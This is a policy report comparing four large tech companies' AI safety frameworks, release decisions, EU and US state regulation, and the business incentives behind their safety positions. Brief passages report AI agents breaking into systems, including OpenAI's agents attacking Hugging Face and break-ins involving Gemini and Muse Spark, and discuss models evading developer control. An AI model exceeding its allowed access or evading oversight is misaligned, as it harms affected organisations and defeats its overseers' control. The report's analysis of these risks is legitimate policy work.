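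| Google delays and protects Deep Think | May to August 2025 | More safety evaluations | Unfinished model, cost of computing | Probably. Moderate evidence for the safeguards, weaker for the delay |
| Microsoft tightens MAI-Image-1's filter | Autumn 2025 | Child safety | Law, reputation | Probably. Moderate evidence |
| Amazon strengthens Nova 2 Lite's filters | Around December 2025 | Results on radiological attacks | Reputation, low cost | Perhaps. Weak to moderate evidence |
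| Microsoft reviews 450 sensitive uses | July 2025 to June 2026 | Oversight of high-impact uses | Legal compliance | Unknown without the number refused |
| Meta withholds Muse Spark's weights | April 2026 | General caution about open release | Protecting its investment, selling access | Possibly. Moderate evidence |
| Meta delays the Muse agent | About April to September 2026 | Safety and security | Quality, liability | Strong evidence of a delay, weak evidence that a commitment caused it |
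| Microsoft previews MAI-Thinking-1 privately | Until August 2026 | Responsible release | Ordinary product trial | Unclear. Weak evidence |
| Meta releases Muse Glimmer's weights | August 2026 | Wider access to AI | Publicity, attracting customers | No sign that it did |
| Google restricts Argon | 30 September to 13 October 2026 | Preventing misuse by hackers | Government relations, sales, competition | Probably, for the safeguards. Weak evidence for the delay |

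In most cases where a commitment probably mattered, the company added a safeguard and still released the model. The frameworks are designed to produce this outcome, so it shouldn't count as a failure. But adding a filter costs much less than cancelling a model, and none of the four companies has publicly cancelled a frontier model because of its framework.

### Why the public record is lopsided

A company has little reason to announce that it refused to release something. The announcement would reveal to competitors what it had been building, might alarm customers, and would draw attention to a dangerous ability that nobody outside knew about. As Samadi points out, the evidence that matters most to these decisions can stay inside the company. The lack of publicly announced cancellations is therefore only weak evidence that no releases were cancelled.

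A delay is more likely to become public when the company can benefit from it. Zuckerberg described Muse's delay after the product was on sale, and three days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. Zuckerberg used the delay to argue that labs can act responsibly on their own. His account may be accurate, but he would have had less reason to mention the delay if it had supported the opposite argument.

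If one company stopped ten models in a year but announced only one of those decisions, outsiders would give it the same credit as a company that stopped one model and announced it. Broken commitments can also go unreported. The Bing test became public about a year and a half afterwards because a former employee of another company talked about it, and there may be other cases that nobody has described.

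Outsiders could judge these decisions better if a company recorded its planned release date before the safety assessment and let an auditor compare it with what happened. Anthropic did part of this on 30 November 2026, when it paused the general release of new advanced models. It also moved the early training of its next model from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei said the training delay was six weeks and called the company's delays costly, but outsiders have only his word for the reason. OpenAI had halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in September after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Microsoft, Meta, Google and Amazon don't appear to have announced a comparable pause between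 October and December 2026.

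## Which commitments the law now enforces

When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 before publishing a model card, critics accused it of breaking its promises, but no regulator could fine it for that. Since 1 January 2026, California has been able to penalise large AI developers for some such lapses.

A statute can make voluntary promises enforceable by requiring developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Each company still decides how much to promise in its framework, but the statute penalises it for departing from what it wrote.

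California, New York and Illinois have laws that hold companies to their own commitments. The EU mostly imposes duties directly, whether or not a company has promised anything.

### The EU's duties for the most capable models

Under the EU's AI Act, every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, inform businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from hackers, as Arab 48 explains. These risks include weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Amazon's framework does not cover harmful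 manipulation or loss of control, so EU law already requires more than Amazon has promised in its framework.

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the Commission can designate other models. An open licence doesn't exempt a model from the duties that apply to such models, so Meta can't avoid them by publishing weights. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to make models released before then, such as Llama 4, comply.

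### Signing the Code of Practice

The EU published a Code of Practice on 10 July 2025 to help developers comply. Independent experts wrote its chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies that sign the safety chapter promise to write a framework, follow it, and report to the Commission's AI Office on each model they bring to market.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft signed the Code, and Meta refused, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, warned that the Act and the Code could slow AI development in Europe and that some requirements might expose trade secrets.

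Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, wrote on LinkedIn in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. He has a point about outside testing, because the Act leaves room for companies to do the testing themselves, and the firmer expectation of outside testers comes from the Code. Henna Virkkunen, the EU technology commissioner, nonetheless told reporters in November 2026 that the Act obliges developers of very capable models to have outside experts test them, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

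Refusing to sign the Code doesn't release Meta from the Act. Meta has to show that it meets the same duties by other adequate means. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers in the EU, describes the choice as signing or complying with the Code's three chapters another way (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In its guidance, the Commission suggests that a company in Meta's position compare its own measures with the Code's and explain the differences, and warns that it may get more requests for information.

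The Commission has said it will focus on whether the three signatories follow the Code, and it may take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. Signing therefore makes compliance easier to demonstrate but doesn't prove it. Meta has not made this public commitment, but it probably still has to do most of the same work.

### What the Commission can do, and what it has done

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order a developer to correct a problem. It can also restrict a model's access to the market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Based on 2025 revenue, the maximum would be about $6 billion for Meta and more than $20 billion for Amazon.

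Edwin Weijdema, a technology executive at the software company Veeam, expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), he says that an order to stop using a system until its owner can prove compliance might hurt more than a fine. That seems right for a company whose model runs inside its search engine or its cloud customers' products.

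These are the formal steps the Commission appears to have taken by early December 2026 that bear on AI safety or on these four companies' AI-related services:

| Date in 2026 | Step | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Late August | First requests for information under the AI Act, on safety and security and on copyright and training data | More than 30 companies, which the Commission did not list |
| 6 November | Further questions about safety incidents | OpenAI and Anthropic |
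| 2 December | Requests under a different law, the Digital Services Act, about apps that make fake nude images | Google, Meta and Apple |

Mätzler dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. A request is an early step and doesn't imply wrongdoing. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the model. It doesn't appear to have announced an evaluation, a formal investigation or a fine under these rules.

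In October Virkkunen said that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received requests, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). She later told ECO that the safety questions had gone to "the largest companies". Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon may well have been among them, but the Commission hasn't confirmed it.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the November questions covered how many incidents had happened, which ones affected the EU, and how OpenAI and Anthropic had changed their practices in response. Virkkunen said that other companies had also had incidents, and that the Commission had learned of some from the press. If Google and Meta were asked similar questions, Gemini's and Muse Spark's break-ins would be obvious subjects.

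Google's case would also be a good test of the Code, whose signatories promise an initial report within five days of learning that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. Google took about seven weeks to confirm the Gemini break-ins publicly. It is unclear whether Google told the AI Office sooner, or whether any of the three businesses was in Europe.

The AI Office has an anonymous channel for whistleblowers inside AI companies and another for businesses that build on a model. It also has a complaints tool open to anyone, but it doesn't cover the duties on general-purpose models. A hospital hacked by a misbehaving model could write to the AI Office, but it would have no dedicated way to complain about the developer's failure to test.

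Campaigners want the Commission to move faster. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, the non-profit that scored the companies' frameworks, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. In November several groups wrote to EU leaders, pointing out that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, including those about computing power.

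The Commission's older cases against Meta and Google concern competition, so they would not establish whether Muse Spark or Gemini is safe. In December 2025 the Commission began investigating whether Meta was unfairly keeping rival AI assistants off WhatsApp and whether Google was using publishers' content on unfair terms, according to Mondaq's *AI Tools Under The Antitrust Spotlight*.

### The laws in California, New York and Illinois

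California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (*SB 53*) took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to write, implement and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they deploy the model, and report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois passed a similar law in 2026.

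| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Disclosure statements from 1 January 2027, audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
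| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Attorney general and a new office in the Department of Financial Services | Attorney general |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |

New York's original penalties were ten times as high. The legislature cut them when it brought the law closer to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

The full duties apply to a developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and took in more than $500 million the previous year. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that the laws cover any developer whose models people in these states can use, even if it is based elsewhere. All four companies pass the revenue test many times over, but only a handful of models had passed 10²⁶ operations when that article was written, and developers seldom publish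 how many operations they used.

A model's size alone doesn't determine whether its training crosses the legal thresholds for computation. A common rule of thumb estimates that computation by multiplying the number of parameters the model uses for each token, or fragment of text, by the number of tokens in its training data, and then by six. Training a model with 800 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens would take about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations if it used every parameter for every token, which is above both the American and the European thresholds. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. If this one used 50 billion, training would take 9 × 10²⁴ operations, below both thresholds.

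Illinois has gone furthest on checking compliance. From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year and give it all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Within 30 days of receiving the audit, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy. The audits could show whether a company ran the tests it promised, which is one of the things outsiders can't verify today.

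California's definition of a critical incident is narrower than the term suggests. It mostly covers deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm, and models that deceive their developers in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. Based on what is public, the break-ins by Gemini and Muse Spark probably wouldn't have qualified.

### Which promises a state could enforce

California can penalise a company for failing to follow its own framework. Illinois can too, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, which describes the bill as it stood before the governor signed it. Both states also forbid materially misleading statements about whether a company is following its framework, except those made in good faith.

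A state would find some of the four companies' promises much easier to enforce than others. Microsoft promises to screen its frontier models at least every six months, so a prosecutor could ask for the dates. Meta promises to train a version of a model in dangerous subjects before releasing the model's weights, so a prosecutor could check whether that version exists. Google requires a safety case for a model that reaches a critical level, and Amazon promises to publish information about its safety evaluation when it launches a frontier model.

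The promises to stop are harder to enforce. Microsoft itself judges whether a risk requires a pause, so a prosecutor would have to show that its staff concluded that one did and carried on anyway, or that no honest assessor could have concluded otherwise. Lawyers could similarly dispute the meaning of Google's "as needed" and Meta's "as appropriate".

Enforcing companies' own promises favours those that promise less. Amazon never promised to halt development, so no state can penalise it for failing to halt. The laws do set some minimum requirements. California's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades its developer's control, and the state requires large developers to review their frameworks every year. If Amazon has trained a model above the threshold, its February 2025 framework, which doesn't mention loss of control, appears to fall short of these requirements.

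Google's late publication of the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card also might not have broken California's law. The law exempts releases whose main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model, so Google could have argued again that the version was experimental, and a court would have had to decide.

Congress could still override these laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws, but an executive order can't repeal them. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July 2026, would have stopped states from adding their own rules on risk transparency, audits and incident reports. In November 2026 one of its sponsors proposed letting stricter state laws stand (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). A Senate draft from September would override state laws but give the federal government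 the power to block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Democrats won both chambers that November, and it isn't yet clear which approach they will take.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies, including Google and Meta, signed a one-page accord. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

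Under the accord, companies are expected to have four layers of oversight: monitoring of what their models can do and whether they stay within their permitted limits, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that oversees the whole process. Zuckerberg reportedly wrote the draft (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). The committee's role resembles the one he had promised Meta's own board in August.

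Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a commentary hostile to the large AI companies, criticizes the accord for using "should" throughout and for requesting controls the signatories already have. According to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the White House said after a meeting on 3 December that the signatories had agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and would "aim to" have the board committees meet by 31 January 2027. The White House announced no penalty for missing either date.

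| | Microsoft | Meta | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Signed | Refused | Signed | Signed |
| White House accord | Did not sign | Signed | Signed | Did not sign |

The companies' signatures are a poor guide to which of them faces the strictest rules. Meta's choices suggest it prefers rules without penalties, but the AI Act applies to it whether or not it signs the Code. Microsoft and Amazon gave up no legal protection by staying out of the accord.

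The accord could become enforceable indirectly. Its text leaves room for governments to write its measures into law later. A signatory could also copy the promise of an outside audit into its published framework, which would let California penalise the company for skipping one. US consumer law already forbids deceptive claims, so a company that falsely advertised an audit could face action by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The day after the signing, the FTC disclosed an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, according to AI Central. Neither named company is among the four in this report.

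### If a company skips a promised assessment

Halden is an invented company with $200 billion in annual revenue, roughly Meta's size. In its framework, Halden promises a biological weapons assessment before every release. It trains a new model, Plover, using more than 10²⁶ operations. In March 2027 a rival launches early, so Halden releases Plover in Europe and the United States without the assessment, and nobody is hurt.

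| Regime | What Halden did wrong | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| EU, if Halden signed the Code | Failed to assess a serious risk, and broke a commitment under the Code | About $6 billion, and possibly an order to restrict or withdraw Plover |
| EU, if it didn't sign | Failed to assess a serious risk, unless it can show that it did so another way | The same |
| California | Departed from its own framework | $1 million |
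| New York | Presumably the same, since its law follows California's closely | $1 million |
| Illinois | Departed from its own framework | $1 million |
| White House accord | Ignored a voluntary standard, if it signed | None |

Suppose Halden also falsely announces that it followed its framework. Each state could treat the statement as a second violation, which would raise the maximum penalty to $2 million in California and $4 million in each of the other two. The $10 million total equals about 26 minutes of Halden's revenue. By comparison, even a 1 per cent chance of the maximum EU fine would cost Halden $60 million on average. The state penalties would give a company little financial reason to wait two weeks for an assessment, though it might fear the publicity or a lawsuit that used a state's findings as evidence.

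Enforcement also depends on someone discovering that the assessment is missing. A Halden employee could report it, and California's law protects such whistleblowers. In Europe, the AI Office should notice a gap in the report that signatories must submit to it. An Illinois auditor would be well placed to spot the omission, but the first audits aren't due until 2028.

An easier option for Halden might be to delete the promise from its framework the day before the release. It would then no longer be departing from its own rules, though California would require it to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. Its duty in Europe to assess the risk would stay the same.

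## Business models, competition and regulation as explanations

Regulation can't fully explain what the four companies say about AI safety, because they said some of it before the laws existed. Suleyman published his book on containment in 2023, before the EU adopted its AI Act or California passed its statute. A safety doctrine may also suit a company's business model, help it against competitors, or reflect what its leaders believe.

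| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Business model | The doctrine permits what the company sells, and changes when its products do | The company gives up income from its main business for the sake of safety |
| Competitive position | Companies that are behind publish their models, and companies that catch up close them | A company in the lead publishes its best model |
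| Legal pressure | Written rules change around legal deadlines and cover what the laws cover | Companies under the same law write very different rules |
| Sincere belief | Leaders hold the same views before and after those views become profitable, and accept costs for them | Views change whenever the incentives do |

More than one of these explanations can be true of the same statement. Openness suited Meta's business, and LeCun, who argued for it, plainly meant what he said. A company's business interests can also affect which sincere people it hires. If two equally sincere scientists apply to run an AI laboratory, and only one thinks publishing models is safe, a company that profits from publishing will probably hire that one. He would then defend publishing because he believes in it, but he would be speaking for the company because his view suits its business.

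### How the companies earn their money

The table covers July to September 2026. Microsoft's figures come from Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026) and ChannelNews' *Microsoft : Azure bondit de 48 %*. Those for Alphabet, Google's parent company, come from ABC Color's *Alphabet gana 200.855 millones de dólares en nueve meses* (2026). Meta (2026) and Amazon (2026) published their own figures.

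| | Total revenue | Cloud computing | Largest other source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $92.3 billion | $33.2 billion (36%) | Microsoft 365 cloud software, $27.8 billion (30%) |
| Meta | $64.6 billion | No separate figure | Advertising, nearly all |
| Alphabet | $127.6 billion | $30.7 billion (24%) | Advertising, $82.0 billion (64%) |
| Amazon | $201.9 billion | $46.0 billion (23%) | Everything outside AWS, mostly retail, $156.0 billion (77%) |

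Almost all of Meta's revenue comes from advertising, as ABC Color's *Meta gana 52.481 millones de dólares en nueve meses* (2026) notes. In his July 2024 letter, Zuckerberg wrote that selling access to AI models wasn't Meta's business, so publishing Llama wouldn't undercut its revenue as it would a closed developer's. Meta mainly uses AI in its own products, and it told investors that AI already brings in substantial extra advertising revenue by keeping people engaged and improving recommendations. Meta therefore benefits when AI gets cheaper, which gave it a good reason to want many free models to be available. Zuckerberg also wanted to avoid depending on another company's closed model, having seen Apple restrict what Meta could build for the iPhone. Both reasons would hold whether or not open models are safe.

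Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing and resell models from several developers. AWS brought in less than 25 per cent of Amazon's sales that quarter but 63 per cent of its operating income. Amazon reported that it had recently added models to Bedrock from OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and the Chinese developers Moonshot AI and Z.ai. Amazon earns money whichever model a customer picks, so it has little reason to frighten customers away from any of them.

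Amazon talks about permissions, monitoring and compliance, as would be expected of a company in its position, because it can sell these alongside any model. In the same results it promotes Strands Box, software that enforces developers' rules for what an agent may do. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also presents safety as a selling point, telling investors in *FY27 Q1* that the company was "earning trust through agent safety and security".

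Google sells advertising and cloud computing and designs its own AI chips, called TPUs. Sales of complete TPU systems were "a meaningful contributor" to the cloud division's growth, according to Haranas (2026), in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*. The cloud division earned $11.1 billion of Alphabet's $40.6 billion operating income that quarter, as Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) reports. Because Google can profit from Gemini, from Claude, or from machines that a rival uses to train its own model, its business model doesn't strongly favour any one safety doctrine.

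### Owning part of the supplier

The cloud companies also own shares in the laboratories whose models they sell. Under a contract announced on 28 October 2025, Microsoft held about 27 per cent of OpenAI's new for-profit company, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. The contract also allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI without OpenAI. OpenAI's finances now affect Microsoft's reported profits. Microsoft's investments in OpenAI reduced its net income by $3.1 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and increased it by $207 million a year later.

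Amazon had committed $8 billion to Anthropic by the end of 2024, and in the third quarter of 2025 it recorded a pre-tax gain of $9.5 billion on its investments in the company. Alphabet's shareholdings lost $8.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which ABC Color, citing CNBC, links to its stakes in SpaceX and Anthropic.

If Amazon warned that Claude was too dangerous to sell, it would hurt both its cloud sales and its investment in Anthropic. This gives Amazon a strong reason to keep quiet about Claude's risks, though no public evidence shows that any of these companies has suppressed a warning for this reason. The investment could also give Amazon a reason to want Anthropic to be careful, since a disaster involving Claude would be expensive for shareholders.

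Business models explain less well why Microsoft's Suleyman writes about superintelligence that nobody knows how to control, while Amazon's leaders hardly mention the subject. Both companies run large clouds, resell rivals' models and own part of a leading laboratory, so they should have similar doctrines. The difference probably comes from the people in charge. Suleyman had published his views before Microsoft hired him, and Amazon has no equally prominent executive with a history of writing about AI catastrophe.

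### What changed after June 2025

Since mid-2025 the companies have come to resemble each other in several ways, which makes it possible to compare the explanations against dated events.

| Date | Company | Change | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Meta | Forms Meta Superintelligence Labs | Competition |
| November 2025 | Microsoft | Forms its Superintelligence team | Business model, through the OpenAI contract |
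| December 2025 | Amazon | Puts its AGI group and chip business under one executive | Competition and business model |
| February 2026 | Microsoft | Adds loss of control to its framework | Law |
| April 2026 | Meta | Keeps the weights of its new flagship private | Competition and business model, perhaps with safety |
| April 2026 | Meta | Adds loss of control to its framework | Law for the timing, belief for some of the content |
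| April 2026 | Google DeepMind | Revises its levels for models that evade oversight | Belief for the subject, perhaps law for the timing |
| By July 2026 | Google DeepMind | Hassabis says he would support a pause if rivals joined | Belief and competition |
| September 2026 | Microsoft | Suleyman backs calls for slower development | Belief, on weak evidence |
| September 2026 | Meta | Zuckerberg argues that labs can act responsibly on their own | Competition and belief |
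| October 2026 | Meta | Publishes the weights of Muse Spark Open | Competition and belief |
| December 2026 | Amazon | Publishes the weights of Ergo | Competition and business model |

### Teams named after superintelligence

Meta renamed its AI operations two months after Llama 4 disappointed developers. Zuckerberg was also recruiting expensive researchers at the time, and an ambitious goal helps attract them. A company that had fallen behind would have reorganised whether or not he believed, as he wrote a month later, that superintelligence was near.

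The timing of Microsoft's new team suggests that the company's contract with OpenAI influenced the decision to create it. Suleyman announced the team on 6 November 2025, nine days after the agreement with OpenAI. In *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) report that he had found the old cap on model size "a big limitation" and said Microsoft AI had spent about a year working towards self-sufficiency. A company that only wanted to depend less on OpenAI would have started such a team at the same time. Suleyman's beliefs better explain why the team's stated aim includes the word "humanist" than why the team exists.

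In December 2025 Amazon restructured its AGI organisation, which had existed well before then, and put models and chips under the same executive. This should make it easier to design each for the other and cut the cost of running them. Later job cuts in the organisation suggest that Amazon treats it much like any other part of the business.

Google didn't need a new unit because DeepMind's founders had set out in 2010 to build AGI. They chose that goal years before chatbots could be sold, which is good evidence that they believed in it. Their choice is weaker evidence of what Google as a whole believes, since Google bought DeepMind only in 2014 and has used its research to improve products ever since.

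When Microsoft adopted the word "superintelligence", Goldman and Kahn thought it was better as marketing than as science. Such names show that the companies want investors and researchers to see them as competing to build the most advanced AI, but not that their leaders agree on how dangerous it would be.

### Closing the best model

Meta's competitive position had just improved when it kept Muse Spark's weights private in April 2026. VentureBeat reported that Muse Spark scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines results from several tests. Llama 4 Maverick had scored 18, and the two leading models scored 57. In October, Zuckerberg called Muse Wonder, Meta's newer and stronger model, "our first frontier model", which implies that the Llama models Meta had given away were never at the frontier.

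The business-model explanation also fits. Meta told investors in October that its superintelligence spending would open "significant new revenue opportunities", though it expected returns to take longer than in its core business. If Meta comes to rely on selling access to its models, Zuckerberg's 2024 reason for giving them away will no longer apply.

Amazon did the opposite, first keeping its Nova models closed and then publishing Ergo, which trails the leading models on most tests. Both moves fit a pattern in which companies give their models away to attract users when they are behind and start charging once they have caught up. Meta followed the pattern again when it published the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 after launching the stronger Wonder.

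Concern for safety could produce the same pattern, since weaker models are usually less dangerous, but safety and competition would lead to different decisions in two kinds of case. If a company had a leading model that testers found harmless, it could safely publish the weights but would have a competitive reason to withhold them. If it had a weak model that was unusually good at biology, it would have a competitive reason to publish the weights, but doing so would be unsafe. None of the four companies appears to have faced either choice in public.

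The move towards closed models is also far from complete. Muse Spark Open is easily large enough to be a serious open release. Google has released its smaller Gemma models with open weights since 2024, including Gemma 4 in April 2026, but has always kept the weights of its flagship Gemini models private. Microsoft lets customers change the weights of its MAI models but not take them out of Azure.

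Access fees alone do not easily explain Meta's continued openness, because some customers will run Spark Open themselves instead of paying for Wonder. Zuckerberg may still believe much of what he writes about spreading power. He also wants American open models to compete with Chinese ones, which by late 2025 accounted for 41 per cent of downloads on platforms such as Hugging Face, according to VentureBeat. The two motives are hard to separate, since he thinks an American lead is itself good for safety.

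Open models can suit cloud companies too, because most people who download a very large model have to rent computers to run it. Amazon could earn money from Ergo this way without charging for the model. But this makes the business-model explanation less useful, because it would fit whether a cloud company published its models or kept them closed.

### Loss of control in the written rules

In the change log for its February 2026 framework, Microsoft describes the revision as a yearly update following the EU's Code of Practice and the California and New York laws. It explicitly ties two of the listed changes to regulation: it matched the framework's scope to that of the regulations and changed its update schedule to fit its legal obligations. The same list includes loss of control, with no separate reason given. The law is clearly the best explanation here. The loss of control entry has no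 thresholds, which is about what one would expect from a company that had to cover the subject before it knew how to test for it.

Meta and Google revised their frameworks two months later. All three revisions came between January 2026, when California's law took effect, and August, when the European Commission gained its enforcement powers.

The law explains less of what Meta wrote. Meta set thresholds for two kinds of loss of control and gave example scores, while Microsoft, which is subject to the same laws, set no such thresholds. Zuckerberg had been writing since July 2025 that Meta's systems were improving themselves, and LeCun, who thought fears of losing control were absurd, had left the company. A change in what Meta's leaders believed probably explains some of the extra detail.

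Belief explains more of Google DeepMind's approach. Its framework covered deceptive alignment in February 2025, five months before the EU published the final Code, and its researchers had studied the problem for years. Drafts of the Code were already circulating by then, so legal pressure may also have contributed.

Amazon is the hardest case for the legal explanation. It signed the Code, but it doesn't appear to have published a framework that mentions loss of control. The Code requires companies to give their full frameworks to the AI Office, but they need to publish only a summary, and only where that helps to reduce risk. Amazon may therefore have a second, private document. It may also have had no model large enough to trigger the duties. If the AI Office said that Amazon had submitted detailed rules on loss of control, the legal explanation would look much stronger, and Amazon's public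 silence would look more like a choice about what to publish.

Meta may worry more about older laws than about the new AI statutes. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to about $18.6 billion to settle claims by 52 attorneys general over social media and teenagers' mental health, while the largest penalty for one violation of California's AI law is $1 million. This difference may help explain why Zuckerberg wrote a month later that labs face significant liability if their models cause harm.

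### Replies to the calls for a slowdown

In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down. Microsoft, Meta, Google DeepMind and Amazon responded very differently.

Zuckerberg replied within three days, using the delay of the Muse agent to argue that labs can act responsibly on their own. A slowdown would have come at a bad time for Meta, which had only just produced what Zuckerberg considered its first frontier model and expected to spend $135 billion to $145 billion on capital expenditures in 2026. If every company stopped at once, Meta would be stuck behind its rivals with very expensive data centres. But Zuckerberg had already written in August, before Amodei's appeal, that even a month's delay could let foreign models pull ahead. His interests and his stated beliefs both gave him reason to oppose a slowdown,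 so we can't tell from his reply which mattered more.

Suleyman backed the calls for slower development and defended regulation, though he wouldn't say whether Microsoft would join a safety pact. Ten months earlier, he had told Goldman and Kahn that David Sacks, who was then advising President Trump on AI, was "totally right" that America should accelerate. He had added that developers should go as fast as they could without letting AI harm people, so his emphasis changed but he didn't strictly contradict himself. The Hugging Face attack is a legitimate reason for the change, since it was the kind of failure he had been warning about.

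A slowdown could help or hurt Microsoft commercially. If OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down and Microsoft didn't, Microsoft's own models could catch up. But Microsoft would lose money on its OpenAI shares if investors lowered OpenAI's valuation, and Azure might rent out less computing power. Because of these conflicting incentives, Suleyman's answer is somewhat better evidence of what he believes than Zuckerberg's is, but it isn't strong evidence because he didn't commit Microsoft to anything.

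Before Amodei's September appeal, Demis Hassabis had said he would support a pause if rivals stopped too, a condition under which Google would never have to stop first. Amazon doesn't appear to have answered the appeal, which is consistent with all three reasons for its silence that its earlier record suggests.

### Documents, beliefs and conduct

The companies have become most alike in their documents. Three of the four now cover loss of control, and they use much of the same vocabulary. But when the law requires a company to write about a danger, the text is little evidence of whether its leaders are worried about it.

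An expensive decision is better evidence of what a company's leaders believe than a paragraph the company had to write anyway, as an example with invented percentages shows. Suppose someone starts with a 50 per cent estimate that the leaders are sincerely worried about loss of control. If worried leaders would include this danger in their framework 90 per cent of the time, and unworried leaders under legal pressure would do so 80 per cent of the time, seeing it there should raise the estimate only to about 53 per cent. If the company instead cancels a profitable model because of the danger, which worried leaders would do 30 per cent of the time and unworried leaders 3 per cent, the estimate should rise from 50 to about 91 per cent.

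The leaders' stated beliefs have moved closer on one point. Suleyman and Zuckerberg both now describe control over AI as a central problem, whereas in 2024 Meta's chief scientist was dismissing the idea that AI would soon endanger people. But Suleyman would address the problem by limiting what the systems can do, and Zuckerberg by giving everyone a system of their own. If superintelligence is as dangerous as Suleyman fears, Zuckerberg's remedy would give billions of people access to it.

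Google and Microsoft have both begun to give models with strong hacking skills to security specialists first. Google did this with Gemini 4 Argon, and the stronger Gemini 4 Carbon will also go to selected cybersecurity experts before its wider release, according to Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*. Those experts are also likely buyers, so the practice is consistent with commercial motives as well as safety ones. Meta, by contrast, let anyone download Spark Open.

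All four companies are also spending heavily to expand. From July to September 2026, capital spending was $51.4 billion at Alphabet, $45.2 billion at Microsoft and $34.9 billion at Meta. Amazon expected to spend about $220 billion over the whole year, according to Financial Express' *Amazon Q3 operating income jumps 61% to $28.1 billion* (2026). Alphabet and Meta both had negative free cash flow that quarter, meaning their capital spending exceeded the cash their operations brought in. Amazon's free cash flow was negative over the previous twelve months.

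Much of this money pays for computers that serve customers and for Amazon's warehouses, so the total doesn't measure spending on more dangerous models. But the companies don't appear to be planning for a long pause. Jassy told investors to expect AWS to grow by more than 40 per cent in both 2027 and 2028. A data centre costs money even when no one is training a model in it, so the more of them a company builds, the more expensive it will be to pause later, even if its leaders sincerely want to.
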